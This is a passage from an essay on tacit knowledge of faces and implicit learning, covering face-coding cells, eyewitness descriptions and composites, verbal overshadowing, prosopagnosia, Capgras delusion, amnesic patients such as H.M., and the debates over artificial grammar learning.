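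If the monkey results carry over to people, the list Leibniz had in mind exists for faces and consists of about 50 numbers. An experimenter could write it down, and a computer could draw the face from it. The son still couldn't tell anyone the numbers, because he has no access to them, and a listener couldn't picture a woman from them anyway.

The results may not carry over to humans. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, argue that monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell faces apart in the laboratory, and that removing the brain region where most of these cells lie has only a small effect on their ability to recognise individuals. They also object that decoding information from brain cells doesn't show that the animal uses those cells to get that information. Different spoken words would probably produce different patterns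 in a monkey's hearing cells too, and a computer might reconstruct the words from them, but this would not explain how humans understand language.

Later work from Tsao's laboratory also suggests that a cell's axis isn't fixed. Shi and colleagues found that for about the first 100 milliseconds, the cells mainly signal that something is a face. Then, within 20 milliseconds, they switch to different axes, which are better for telling one face from another. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compared faces that monkeys knew with faces they didn't. In two of the three regions studied, the cells at first used the same axes for both, but then moved to different axes for the familiar faces. A computer trained to read the later responses to unfamiliar faces did badly on familiar ones. Getting to know a face may therefore change how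 the brain represents it, and describing the face to a stranger can't reproduce that change.

### How much a description has to convey

The size of the task can be worked out in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question that splits the remaining candidates in half. There are about 8.3 billion people, and

log₂(8,300,000,000) ≈ 33

so 33 such questions are enough to single out any one of them. Ten perfect features, each of which rules out half of the people left, still leave

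8,300,000,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 8,100,000

or about 8 million people. This is Polanyi's remark about descriptions fitting millions of others, with a number attached. Fifty independent measurements would be plenty, even if each did no more than halve the field.

The stranger at the station has an easier job because he only has to choose among the people on the platform. Seven features that each ruled out half of the remaining people would be enough to pick out one person in a hundred, and a red coat alone might be enough.

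Real features are much less useful than perfect ones. Most do not split people in half, and a person is more likely to have a common feature than a rare one. If 80% of people share each of ten features, about 890 million people still fit the description. Features also go together, so someone who has heard "blond" learns less from "blue eyes". Describers also make mistakes. If each of ten features has a 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time, so a searcher who rules out anyone who doesn't fit will miss the right person about two times in three.

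People also mention few features, and tend to choose the same ones. For *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, 18 volunteers described two men who played culprits, and the researchers kept the features that at least half of the volunteers mentioned. The resulting descriptions were of two white men in their early twenties with light brown hair. They differed only in that one man had blue eyes and a thin face, and the other had a round face. Handler and Frühholz's *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification* (2021) reports that witnesses remembered age, ethnicity and height most accurately. These details help narrow down a crowd but give almost no information about a face.

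### Strangers working from descriptions

Tests of how well strangers can use descriptions of faces have given mixed results. Tyler and colleagues mention an older study in which people read a description and chose among five faces. They were right 27% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a later study by Kramer and Gous, the describer looked at a photograph while talking, so memory played no part, and the listener tried to find a different photograph of the same person among ten. Listeners were right 23% of the time, which is poor but more than twice the 10% expected from guessing.

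Tyler and colleagues got better results by letting people talk to each other. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with one photograph, and had to decide whether they were looking at the same person. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 81% for students who could see both photographs. Having to put the faces into words therefore lowered accuracy by only about nine percentage points, and much of the difficulty lies in comparing unfamiliar faces at all.

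Talking reduced accuracy only when the two photographs showed different people. Students who looked noticed this 77% of the time, and students who talked 58%. When the photographs showed the same person, students who talked did as well as students who looked (87% and 86%). A description such as "straight eyebrows" probably fits both faces, and the researchers suggest that someone who hears a feature described is inclined to agree that her own photograph has it too.

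In another experiment, the researchers asked 36 people to write descriptions of ten young men while looking at their photographs, and offered prizes for the descriptions that worked best. Other people then used each description to pick the right man from four faces, using a new photograph of him. They chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A perfect choice among four faces requires two bits of information, and 62% correct amounts to about 0.4 bits if the wrong answers were spread evenly. This figure understates how much the descriptions conveyed, because all four men were similar in age and build and details like "young man" didn't help people choose, but it is still little information for several dozen words.

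Some people described faces better than others. Readers picked the right face 65% of the time from descriptions by "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and 60% of the time from descriptions by ordinary people. The researchers also gave new readers the three best and three worst descriptions of each face. These readers picked the right face 43% of the time from the worst descriptions and at least 90% of the time from the best. So when the choice is among four similar men, someone can usually describe the face well enough, even if most people can't.

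If faces are hard to describe because they involve too many quantities, longer descriptions should work better. When ordinary describers wrote the descriptions, readers were right 58% of the time with those under 50 words and 62% with longer ones. For super-recognisers' descriptions, length made no difference. This is weak evidence, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the data and people may write more about faces they find difficult. But it does suggest that adding more words of the same kind helps little.

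### Building a face by choosing

Police have long tried to get more out of witnesses than a plain description. *Race and statistics in facial recognition* recounts that the French police official Alphonse Bertillon introduced standard instructions for giving "spoken portraits" at the end of the nineteenth century. The Los Angeles police adopted Identikit in 1959, and British police adopted Photo-Fit in 1970. Both systems supplied catalogues of eyes, noses, mouths and chins. The witness described the face, then assembled a likeness, known as a composite, from the parts.

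EvoFIT, a more recent computer program, relies less on description. According to *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, it shows the witness grids of 18 computer-generated faces. The witness picks the ones that look most like the culprit overall, and the program "breeds" them, combining their characteristics to produce a new set of faces. *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?* describes a version in which witnesses go through this process twice, then adjust such things as skin tone and the fullness of the face, and finally add hair. A witness who picks one face out of 18 gives the program up to 4.2 bits of information without naming a single feature.

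Police publish a composite hoping that someone who knows the culprit will name him, so researchers judge composites by how often people name them correctly. In 2011 Charlie Frowd, the developer of EvoFIT, and his colleagues compared it with a typical system based on separate features. Participants made composites of a face they had seen two days earlier. Other people correctly named 24.5% of the EvoFIT composites and 4.2% of those made from separate features.

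People evidently know more about a face they have seen than they can convey by describing and assembling its parts. Witnesses who use a catalogue also choose from pictures, so avoiding words can't explain all of the gain from EvoFIT. With EvoFIT, witnesses judge each feature as part of a whole face. Even so, about three-quarters of attempts to name the person failed. Some of the information is probably lost from the witness's memory, and no method of questioning can recover it.

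### When describing gets in the way

Police normally ask witnesses to describe a face before making a composite of it. Brown, Portch and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating the role of verbalization of faces for composite production*, point out that describing a face can make it harder to recognise.

Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that describing a face can make it harder to recognise, an effect they called "verbal overshadowing". Their participants watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber while others did an unrelated task, and afterwards all of them tried to find him among eight photographs. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out.

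Later studies often found a smaller effect or none, so in 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated two of the original experiments. Participants who described the robber 20 minutes after the video, just before seeing the photographs, were 16 percentage points less likely to identify him than those who did not describe him. When participants described him straight after the video and saw the photographs 20 minutes later, the difference was only 4 points. The effect is real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends heavily on timing.

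Researchers disagree about why describing a face can make a witness worse at identifying it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler thought that the description interferes with the visual memory, so that the witness partly remembers her own words instead of the face. Others think the memory is intact, but that describing the face gets people to focus on details, and they keep doing this when they look at the photographs. According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research favours this view. A third possibility is that describing a face makes people cautious. Someone who has just spent five minutes struggling to describe a man may conclude that she doesn't remember him well, and decline to pick anyone.

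To distinguish poor memory from caution, researchers have to include line-ups without the culprit. A witness whose memory has got worse will pick more innocent people, or at least no fewer, while a witness who has become cautious will pick fewer people, whether guilty or innocent. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, included such line-ups in a study of 2,000 people. The participants watched a video of a man stealing a handbag and, 20 minutes later, either described him or listed capital cities.

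| | Listed capitals | Described the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–30: picked the thief when he was there | 60% | 44% |
| Aged 18–30: estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Aged 60 and over: picked the thief when he was there | 37% | 20% |
| Aged 60 and over: estimated rate of picking an innocent suspect | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Both kinds of choice became rarer, and the researchers found no significant change in people's ability to tell the thief from innocent men. Describing him seems to have made people more cautious about choosing. Among the young people whose line-up included the thief, 116 of the 250 who had described him said he was not there, compared with 76 of the 250 who had listed capitals. Almost the same number in each group picked the wrong man (24 and 23).

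It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An earlier study that Holdstock and colleagues describe used a similar design and found that describing the robber after a delay did make people worse at telling guilty from innocent. The delayed descriptions also contained more features that everyone in the line-up shared. A witness who relies on "short brown hair" instead of a more useful memory cannot identify the robber when all the men have short brown hair. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* adds that the extra errors are typically wrong choices rather than refusals to choose, which is the opposite of what Holdstock and colleagues found.

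Describing a face sometimes helps people remember it, which the theory that words damage the memory also has to explain. In *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (2026), Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues showed students a series of faces and, after each face, had them either describe it or do arithmetic. On a scale where zero means guessing, students who had described some of the faces scored about 0.74 at telling old faces from new ones, and those who had only done arithmetic scored 0.41. It made little difference whether they described features or gave impressions of the person's character, such as "a trouble maker". The description came immediately after the face and some time passed before the test, which is roughly the reverse of the conditions in which describing does harm.

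Whichever explanation is right, how well people describe a face seems only loosely related to how well they recognise it. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, found that children and adults who described a face more accurately were no better at identifying it. In the experiment by Weatherford and colleagues, students who listed more features of a face were slightly more confident when they later judged whether they had seen it, but no better at remembering which of two series it had appeared in.

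## Patients whose actions show what they cannot report

Some people with brain damage cannot say whose face they are seeing when they look at a relative, although their bodies still respond differently to relatives and strangers. Faces may be hard to describe because they involve too many quantities, but that can't explain this failure, since the answer can be as short as "my mother". Other patients get better at a task from day to day but insist each time that they have never done it before. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how researchers from the 1950s to the 1970s kept finding this pattern in different groups of patients, who responded appropriately to things they denied seeing or remembering.

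### Faces that patients say they do not know

Prosopagnosia is the loss of the ability to recognise faces, usually after damage to the lower rear part of the brain. People who have it can see that they are looking at a face, and they still recognise their friends by voice, but they can't tell whose face it is.

Bauer (1984), in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia*, tested one such man with the "guilty knowledge test", which examiners use to check whether a suspect recognises the details of a crime. People sweat slightly when something matters to them, and this makes their skin conduct electricity better. Bauer showed the man faces he ought to have known and read out five names for each, one of them correct. The man did no better than guessing when asked to choose the right name, but his skin response was largest for that name about 60% of the time, compared with the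 20% expected by chance.

Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, showed patients familiar and unfamiliar faces. The patients produced larger skin responses to the familiar faces, even though they said they didn't recognise them. Psychologists use the term covert recognition for any bodily or behavioural response to a familiar face that the person says they do not recognise.

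A larger response to familiar faces could come from a vague sense that the person is important, with no information about who it is, but Bauer's patient must have had some remaining link between a particular face and a particular name. Other tests also suggest such links. Patients learn to pair faces with names faster when the names are correct, and an unrecognised face can affect how quickly they sort a printed name into "politician" or "pop star" (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024, *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia*).

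The skin response hardly counts as knowledge, because a man whose palms sweat when his wife walks in, but who doesn't greet her, is not acting on anything he knows. The faster learning is a better candidate because it helps the patient do something, though he has no idea why some names are easier to learn.

### A cut connection or a weak signal

Researchers first thought that these patients might have a working face recognition system that had lost its connection to awareness, which would make them a pure case of stored knowledge that can't be stated. Then in 1990 Justine Sergent and Michel Poncet showed a patient known as PV eight faces at once and asked her to name them, which she couldn't do. When they told her that all eight people had the same profession, she said that they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details of the eighth. She said they were the first faces she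 had recognised in 15 years. She then did the same with eight actors, but recognised no singers or television personalities. When she was shown the faces one at a time afterwards, she could not identify any of them, including those she had just named.

Pitcher and colleagues got a similar result without grouping people by profession. Their patient, Herschel, was 66 and had had two strokes. They showed him six photographs each of ten famous people and ten strangers, first one at a time and then all six of each person together. In the first session he recognised no single photograph of King Charles, Paul McCartney or the politician Priti Patel, but he recognised all three when he saw their six photographs together. He never claimed to know a stranger. Five weeks later he again recognised McCartney from the group of photographs, but not Patel.

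Most researchers came to prefer the idea that the recognition system itself is damaged but still works a little, because extra photographs should not help if the connection to awareness were missing. Suppose a face has to produce 10 units of activity before a person knows whose it is, while 2 units are enough to affect the skin or speed up learning. A healthy brain produces 15 units from one photograph, but a damaged one produces only 4, so the patient sweats without recognising anybody. Three photographs at once might produce 12 units, which is enough for recognition.

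In 1993 Martha Farah and colleagues showed that covert recognition can occur in an artificial neural network that has no separate system for it. They trained a small network to link faces with names and then removed some of its units. The damaged network rarely produced the right name, but it relearned correct face-name pairs faster than incorrect ones. This doesn't prove that patients' brains work the same way, and a defender of the older account could say that the connection to awareness is weak, not absent. But then the two accounts predict much the same results, and neither requires a complete store of knowledge about faces that the patient cannot access.

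### The mother who looks right

People with Capgras delusion seem to have the opposite problem. They believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually a parent, spouse or child. *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes a 30-year-old man, DS, who developed the delusion after a head injury in a traffic accident. He said of his father, "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't." In *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, Ramachandran calls the patient Arthur and reports that he said of his mother, "She looks just like my mom but it isn't her."

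DS never took his parents for impostors when he talked to them on the telephone. When the experimenter asked why a stranger would pretend to be his father, DS found it surprising too, and suggested that his father might have hired the man to look after him and pay his bills. His answer is a confabulation, a false account that the speaker gives without intending to deceive.

Bauer had proposed that the brain processes faces along two routes, one leading to conscious recognition and the other to an emotional response, and that only the emotional route still works in prosopagnosia. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested in 1990 that in Capgras delusion only the conscious route works, so that the patient sees his mother's face, feels nothing, and concludes that the woman is someone else. They predicted that such patients would recognise familiar faces without producing the usual skin response.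 In 1997 Ellis and his colleagues tested five patients and, as *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* recounts, confirmed the prediction.

Hirstein and Ramachandran tested DS three times and compared him with six students. The table gives average skin responses in microsiemens, a unit of electrical conductance.

| | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
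|---|---|---|
| DS, first test | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DS, second test | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DS, third test | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Students (lowest to highest average) | 0.19 to 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.27 |

None of the differences for DS was statistically significant. But each test included only three to seven familiar faces, and in the first test he responded four times as strongly to them as to the unfamiliar ones. One of the six students also showed no significant difference. Hirstein and Ramachandran call their result "highly tentative", which seems right, though the results from the five patients of Ellis and colleagues make it more believable.

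The two-route account also fits the anatomy poorly. Bauer's emotional route runs through the upper part of the brain's visual system, but Hirstein and Ramachandran point out that Capgras patients more often have damage lower down, in the temporal lobes. The upper route also deals mainly with the edges of the visual field, whereas people look straight at a face they know. Hirstein and Ramachandran prefer an account with a single route for recognising faces, which in DS has lost its link to the amygdala and other areas involved in emotion.

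Either way, a missing emotional response can't be enough to cause the delusion. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel and Damasio, 1995) describes four patients with damage low in the front of the brain who recognised familiar faces normally but showed no larger skin response to them than to unfamiliar ones. They did not think their relatives were impostors. DS could have said "I know that's my father, but I no longer feel any warmth". Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that to believe his father was an impostor, he would have needed a further injury to whatever normally rejects absurd explanations.

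Conscious recognition is sometimes impaired in Capgras delusion. DS once insisted that photographs of one model showed three different women. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* describes JH, a patient with dementia who had trouble judging whether faces and voices belonged to famous people. So describing the delusion as prosopagnosia in reverse is useful as a first approximation, but probably not much more.

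### H.M. and the star in the mirror

In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The man, whom researchers called H.M., had far fewer seizures afterwards but could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Nine years later his IQ was 118, but he scored only 64 on a memory scale with an average of 100. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) quotes him as saying, "Every day is alone in itself".

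Brenda Milner gave H.M. a drawing of a star with a double outline and asked him to draw a line between the outlines while watching his hand only in a mirror. This is awkward at first because some movements appear reversed. H.M. made 30 attempts over three days and became good at it, starting each day roughly where he had left off. He did not remember having practised. Near the end he said that he would have expected it to be difficult, but he seemed to have done pretty well.

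Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found something similar in 1980 with a less physical skill. They had amnesic patients read words in mirror writing on three days and again about three months later. The patients improved as fast as healthy people and kept the improvement, though some did not remember the earlier sessions. But healthy readers gained more when the same words came up again, because they also remembered the words.

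Many researchers took such results to show that a skill doesn't depend on knowing facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, disagree. Someone had to tell H.M. each day what to do with the star and the mirror, so he knew the relevant facts while he was drawing. They argue that he kept greater precision of movement overnight, which is only one part of a skill. A tennis player, for example, also has to know which shot to play. Stanley and Krakauer are right that H.M. could not have taken up mirror drawing by himself. But the improvement he kept was still something he had learned and could not report, whether or not it counts as a skill.

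### What the hippocampus is needed for

Squire and others explain these cases by dividing memory into systems. The hippocampus and the areas around it are necessary for forming new declarative memories, but other parts of the brain can learn skills and habits without those areas. H.M. could still remember his school years, hold a short list of digits in mind and follow a joke, so none of these abilities seems to require the tissue he had lost.

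The distinction between skills and facts does not fully explain what H.M. could learn, though. Milner and colleagues describe a maze that he had to trace from bolt to bolt with a stylus, guided by a click at each wrong turn. Healthy people learned it in fewer than 25 attempts, and H.M. made no progress in 215. The task involves hand movements, but the path has 28 choices, and most people learn it by remembering the turns. When the researchers covered all but a very short path, he learned that path in 155 attempts and still remembered much of it six days later.

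He also improved at identifying incomplete drawings. His errors fell from 21 to 11 when he repeated the test an hour later, although he didn't remember taking it. Healthy men's average fell from 25.5 errors to 3.6. Milner and colleagues point out that the healthy men could recall the names of the objects and try them out on the drawings. The same test can therefore draw on both kinds of memory, and a patient's score measures performance without one of them.

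H.M. did acquire some new declarative knowledge. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a half-dollar coin and said that he had been assassinated, although the assassination took place ten years after H.M.'s operation. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* notes that roughly the back half of his hippocampus was partly intact, though nobody established whether it still worked. The operation also destroyed nearly all of his amygdala, so it is hard to infer from his case what any one structure does.

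Non-declarative memory is not a tidy category either. Reber (2013) complains that researchers generally define it by an absence, either of awareness or of any need for the hippocampal system. Such a definition can group together kinds of memory that have little else in common. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* reports that damage to the hippocampal system also impairs some learning of sequences that people pick up without intending to. The system may therefore be needed for certain kinds of complicated association, whether or not the person can describe them.

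### Choosing the right object for no reason

In mirror drawing, a patient learns something that would be hard to put into words anyway. A better way to test whether a patient can retain knowledge he cannot report would be to teach him something easy to say, such as "it's under the sponge".

Hood, Postle and Corkin (1999), in *An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task*, showed H.M. ten pairs of household objects, one pair at a time. One object in each pair always had a dime hidden under it. Healthy people of his age went from 47% correct to 90% within a day. After six days H.M. was at 50%, no better than guessing. In a second experiment he rose from 42% to 62%, but in a third both he and another amnesic patient, P.N., did no better than guessing.

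H.M. often said he was choosing the "most useful" object, though his opinion of which one that was kept changing. Oddly, he learned to recognise the objects themselves, and at the end of the third experiment he could pick them out from similar ones 90% of the time, but he still had no idea which of them hid the dimes.

In 2005 Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire reported on two men, E.P. and G.P., with very large injuries to the hippocampus and surrounding areas. The men spent many weeks practising choosing the correct object from each of eight pairs. Healthy people learned the task in a session or two. E.P. and G.P. needed more than 25 sessions and over 1,000 trials, but eventually chose correctly more than 80% of the time. At the start of every session they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects. E.P. said he couldn't call it memory, but somehow "the hand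 goes for it".

H.M. may have failed because he had at most 420 trials in any one experiment. His rule about useful objects may also have interfered.

This is probably the clearest case in the clinical literature of someone acting on knowledge that he cannot state, even though it would be easy to put into words. Stanley and Krakauer's objection has less force here because the instructions told the men to find the correct object but not which one it was, and choosing the right object does not depend on moving more precisely.

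But the two men could use what they had learned only when the objects appeared in the usual pairs. When Bayley and colleagues put all 16 objects on the table together and asked them to sort the correct ones from the rest, the men did poorly, even though sorting requires no words. Healthy people had no difficulty, since someone who knows that the sponge is correct can use that fact in any arrangement. So the men had not learned ordinary facts that they were merely unable to state. They were in a similar position to Gareth Evans's rat, which could avoid the poison but do nothing else with what it had learned.

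### What a dissociation shows

A patient who passes one test and fails another has a single dissociation. This doesn't show that the tests draw on different systems, because one test may just be harder. In the example with units of activity, the same weak signal was enough to affect the skin but not enough for recognition. This reasoning applies whenever a researcher compares a sensitive measure with a demanding one, such as asking someone to name a face.

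A double dissociation, in which another patient has the opposite pattern, is better evidence. Milner and colleagues compared H.M. with K.M., who had lost the front of both frontal lobes. K.M. made only one mistake when picking out 12 faces he had seen 90 seconds earlier, but did badly on a card-sorting test in which the rule kept changing, because he went on using old rules. H.M. sorted the cards well but did badly with the faces. If remembering faces were just the harder task, K.M. should have failed at it too.

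Even so, researchers have to know what each test measures. Tranel and Damasio's frontal patients recognised faces without the usual skin response, while the patients with prosopagnosia had the response without the recognition. Tranel and Damasio infer that separate systems handle the emotional significance of a face and the facts about the person. But the frontal injury might have interfered with the skin response itself. H.M. showed no skin response even to electric shocks that healthy people found painful, though he appeared to notice them, so his missing response is not evidence that he failed to detect them covertly. The frontal group also had only four patients, and natural injuries rarely follow anatomical boundaries.

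Researchers also disagree about whether patients who deny knowing something are completely unaware of it. They may have a faint impression and not think it worth mentioning. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that this could explain blindsight. A patient asked "Did you see anything?" has to decide how much counts as seeing, which he doesn't have to do when asked "Was it a cross or a circle?" So a cautious patient with very poor conscious vision might say no to the first question and do well on the second. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that caution explains some of the findings, but that in other cases patients are clearly less aware than their ability to tell things apart would suggest, even if they have some awareness.

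It can help to ask patients how confident they are, because someone who is more confident when he is right than when he is wrong presumably has some access to what he knows. JH, the Capgras patient with dementia, was more confident when he judged correctly who was famous, and the researchers took this as evidence that he was relying on conscious recognition. Experimenters could also ask a patient with prosopagnosia how confident he is when he is forced to guess at names.

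Caution is a poor explanation for E.P. and G.P.'s results. They had to put each of the 16 objects into one of two groups, so they had nothing to gain by withholding a faint impression, and they still sorted them badly.

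## Laboratory experiments on learning without being able to say what was learned

Evidence from injured patients is hard to interpret because nobody chose what the injury would destroy. Since the 1960s, psychologists have also tried to give healthy people knowledge that they can use but not state. The experimenter invents a rule, has people practise on material that follows it, and then tests what they can do and what they can say. Psychologists call it implicit learning when people pick up a regularity without intending to and cannot state it afterwards.

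### Learning a grammar from examples

Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" in 1967 with an experiment on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar, which is a set of positions with permitted moves between them. This table gives a small grammar of the same type. A string starts at position 1. The writer picks one of the letters listed there, moves to the position it leads to, and repeats this until reaching "stop".

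| Position | Letters you may write, and where each leads |
|---|---|
| 1 (start) | T → 2, V → 3 |
| 2 | P → 2, X → 3 |
| 3 | S → 4, V → stop |
| 4 | X → 3, T → stop |

The strings TPXST, VSXV and TXV are legal. TPSXV is illegal because S can never directly follow P. Only 4 of the 3,125 possible five-letter strings of these letters are legal.

Reber's participants memorized legal strings in what they thought was a memory experiment, without ever seeing the grammar. Reber then told them that the strings had followed rules, without saying which, and asked them to sort new strings into legal and illegal. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy in later studies is typically about 65%. But people in these experiments can't describe the rules in much detail (Knowlton and Squire, 1996), and Reber concluded that his participants had learned the grammar unconsciously.

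Participants can describe some of what they learned, though. In 1989 Robert Mathews and colleagues periodically stopped participants and had them explain to an unseen partner how to choose. Other people then tried the task using only these explanations. They did better than chance but worse than the people who had learned from the strings.

### Lights, sugar and weather

In 1987 Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer sat people in front of four lights and asked them to press the button under whichever came on. For some participants the lights kept repeating a ten-step order, 4 2 3 1 3 2 4 3 2 1, and for others the order was random. After several hundred presses the people with the repeating order had become much faster, and the others had hardly improved. Most healthy participants noticed that something was repeating. Patients with amnesia did not notice, but they got faster too. Psychologists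 call this the serial reaction time task. They now often switch to a new order near the end, because people will slow down if they had learned the old order and not just got better at pressing buttons.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) put participants in charge of an imaginary sugar factory. On each turn they chose the number of workers, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. With output P in thousands of tons and workforce W in hundreds, the computer used the formula

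P(now) = 2W − P(before) + r

where r is −1, 0 or 1 at random. If output was 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers, it jumps to about 12,000. If she leaves the workforce alone, it falls back to about 6,000. She would do better to hire 700 or 800 workers first and go up to 900 once output is near the target.

Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about how output would respond to a given change. Instruction in how to control the factory improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to give a reason for each decision as they made it. If the questions had simply been harder than the task, instruction should not have improved the answers without also improving control.

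In the weather prediction task, participants see one to three cards with geometric shapes, predict rain or sun, and then learn the answer. One card might go with sun about 75% of the time, and the others about 57%, 43% and 25%, so remembering a particular trial doesn't help much. Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire reported in 1996 that amnesic patients improved about as much as healthy people over the first 50 trials, while patients with Parkinson's disease, which impairs a set of structures deep in the brain called the basal ganglia, did not improve. Afterwards, the Parkinson's patients could answer questions about the session normally, but the amnesic patients could not. This double dissociation between the patient groups suggests that the basal ganglia support a gradual kind of learning that needs no memory of the training.

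### Asking about the right thing

Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed this literature in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning in any of the areas they examined. They require any comparison between performance and report to meet two criteria. The information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information people actually used to do the task. The sensitivity criterion requires the test of what people can report to be as good at detecting knowledge as the test of what they can do.

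Experiments on grammar learning may fail the information criterion. A participant who has studied strings from the small grammar above might have noticed only that XV and ST are common and that PS never occurs, which is enough to reject TPSXV. If the experimenter asks for "the rules", the participant will have little to say because she never learned them, even though she could easily have said that PS looks wrong.

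Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested this idea with French psychology students. Some students studied 20 legal strings for ten minutes. Others studied the same material cut up into 51 separate pairs of letters, so they had no chance to learn anything about whole strings. Both groups then judged the same new strings, and the students who had seen only pairs judged them as well as the rest. (The prediction left out strings with an illegal first or last letter, which nobody could learn to spot from pairs.)

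Their next experiment used illegal strings made entirely of legal pairs. TXVST is an example in the small grammar. TX, XV, VS and ST all occur in legal strings, but a legal string that begins TXV must end there. Students who had studied whole strings were extremely poor at rejecting such strings, though better than chance, so they had learned only a little more than pairs. *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning* adds that training on pairs matches normal training only when the test strings make the position of the pairs irrelevant.

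Perruchet and Pacteau also checked whether students were aware of the pairs by asking a separate group which ones they recognised. They then calculated how accurately someone would judge whole strings using only that recognition. The predicted accuracy was high enough to account for the students' actual judgements. Donelson Dulany and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 1984, when they asked people to mark the part of each string that made it legal or illegal. The marked parts predicted people's judgements, leaving no significant remainder to attribute to a hidden grammar.

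Quine raised the same difficulty about the grammars of natural languages. If a person's choices fit a rule she doesn't have, her failure to state that rule is not evidence of tacit knowledge.

The defenders' best reply comes from studies of amnesia. Knowlton and Squire found that amnesic patients sorted strings as well as healthy people did, but were worse at recognising the letter fragments they had studied. If sorting relied on consciously remembered fragments, the patients should have sorted badly too. They also did as well as healthy people when the test strings followed the old grammar but used new letters, which suggests that they had learned something more abstract than pairs of letters. But a simple program that stores only pairs and triples of letters can handle new letters better than people do, so success with them doesn't require a grammar. The patients' poor recognition is harder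 to dismiss. It suggests that a person can use fragments without being able to identify them, which would still be tacit knowledge, though of something much simpler than a grammar.

The other tasks have similar problems. In Nissen and Bullemer's ten-step order, lights 2 and 3 come on three times each and lights 1 and 4 only twice, so a person could gain some speed by expecting the middle lights, without knowing the order. Someone running the sugar factory may just remember that hiring 800 workers worked when output was 6,000. In 1989 Pierre-Jean Marescaux and colleagues found that people answered questions about the factory better when the questions described situations they had met. In 2006 David Lagnado, Ben Newell and colleagues asked people to rate, during the weather task, how much they were relying on each card, and the ratings showed a fair amount of insight. A questionnaire at the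 end may miss this because people have forgotten or because the questions are too general.

Shanks and St. John knew of only one study that came close to showing two learning systems behaving in opposite ways. Neil Hayes and Broadbent had people try to make a computer "person" friendly by choosing their own level of friendliness on a scale from 1 to 12. In an easy version, the computer's attitude was the participant's latest choice minus 2, give or take 1. In a hard version, the same rule applied to the choice before that. People could describe the easy version accurately but not the hard one.

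Hayes and Broadbent then changed the "minus 2" to "plus 2" without warning. This disrupted people more in the hard version. But when people also had to say random letters or digits, which occupies conscious thought, the change disrupted them more in the easy version. One would expect this if people learned the hard version by a process that doesn't need conscious thought. However, when Robin Green and David Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993, the change disrupted both versions about equally, with or without the extra task.

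### Weak tests of awareness

Much of the later argument has been about the sensitivity criterion and an experiment called contextual cueing. People search a screen full of L shapes for a single T and report which way it is turned. Half of the screens repeat throughout the session. People gradually find the T faster on the repeated screens than on new ones, so they must have learned something about the repeated screens. At the end, the experimenter mixes repeated screens with new ones and asks which look familiar. If people do no better than chance, the usual conclusion is that they learned unconsciously.

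Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 awareness tests from 73 studies. People scored significantly above chance in 21.5% of the tests. If nobody had any awareness, only about 5% would have come out significant by luck, so the nonsignificant results in the other 78.5% are weaker support for unconscious learning than they seem.

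Vadillo and colleagues pooled the 96 tests that reported enough detail and found a small but clear degree of awareness. The average was still above zero when they left out every test that had been significant on its own. Longer tests were also more likely to detect awareness. In an earlier experiment by Shanks and a colleague, people's scores did not differ reliably from chance over 24 questions but did over 96. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, gives the average power of these tests as about 0.2, so they would miss awareness of that size about four times in five.

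Vadillo and colleagues conclude that learning in these experiments was conscious, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. An above-average score on a recognition test shows that some people know something about some of the screens, but not that this knowledge made them faster. The figures do, however, remove most of the evidence that people knew nothing.

A crude measure can also miss implicit learning. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, combined an artificial grammar with a reaction time task to measure learning without asking participants for a conscious decision. They found no learning of the grammar in three experiments. The participants may have learned nothing, or reaction times may have been too crude to show what they learned.

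### Picking out the people who failed

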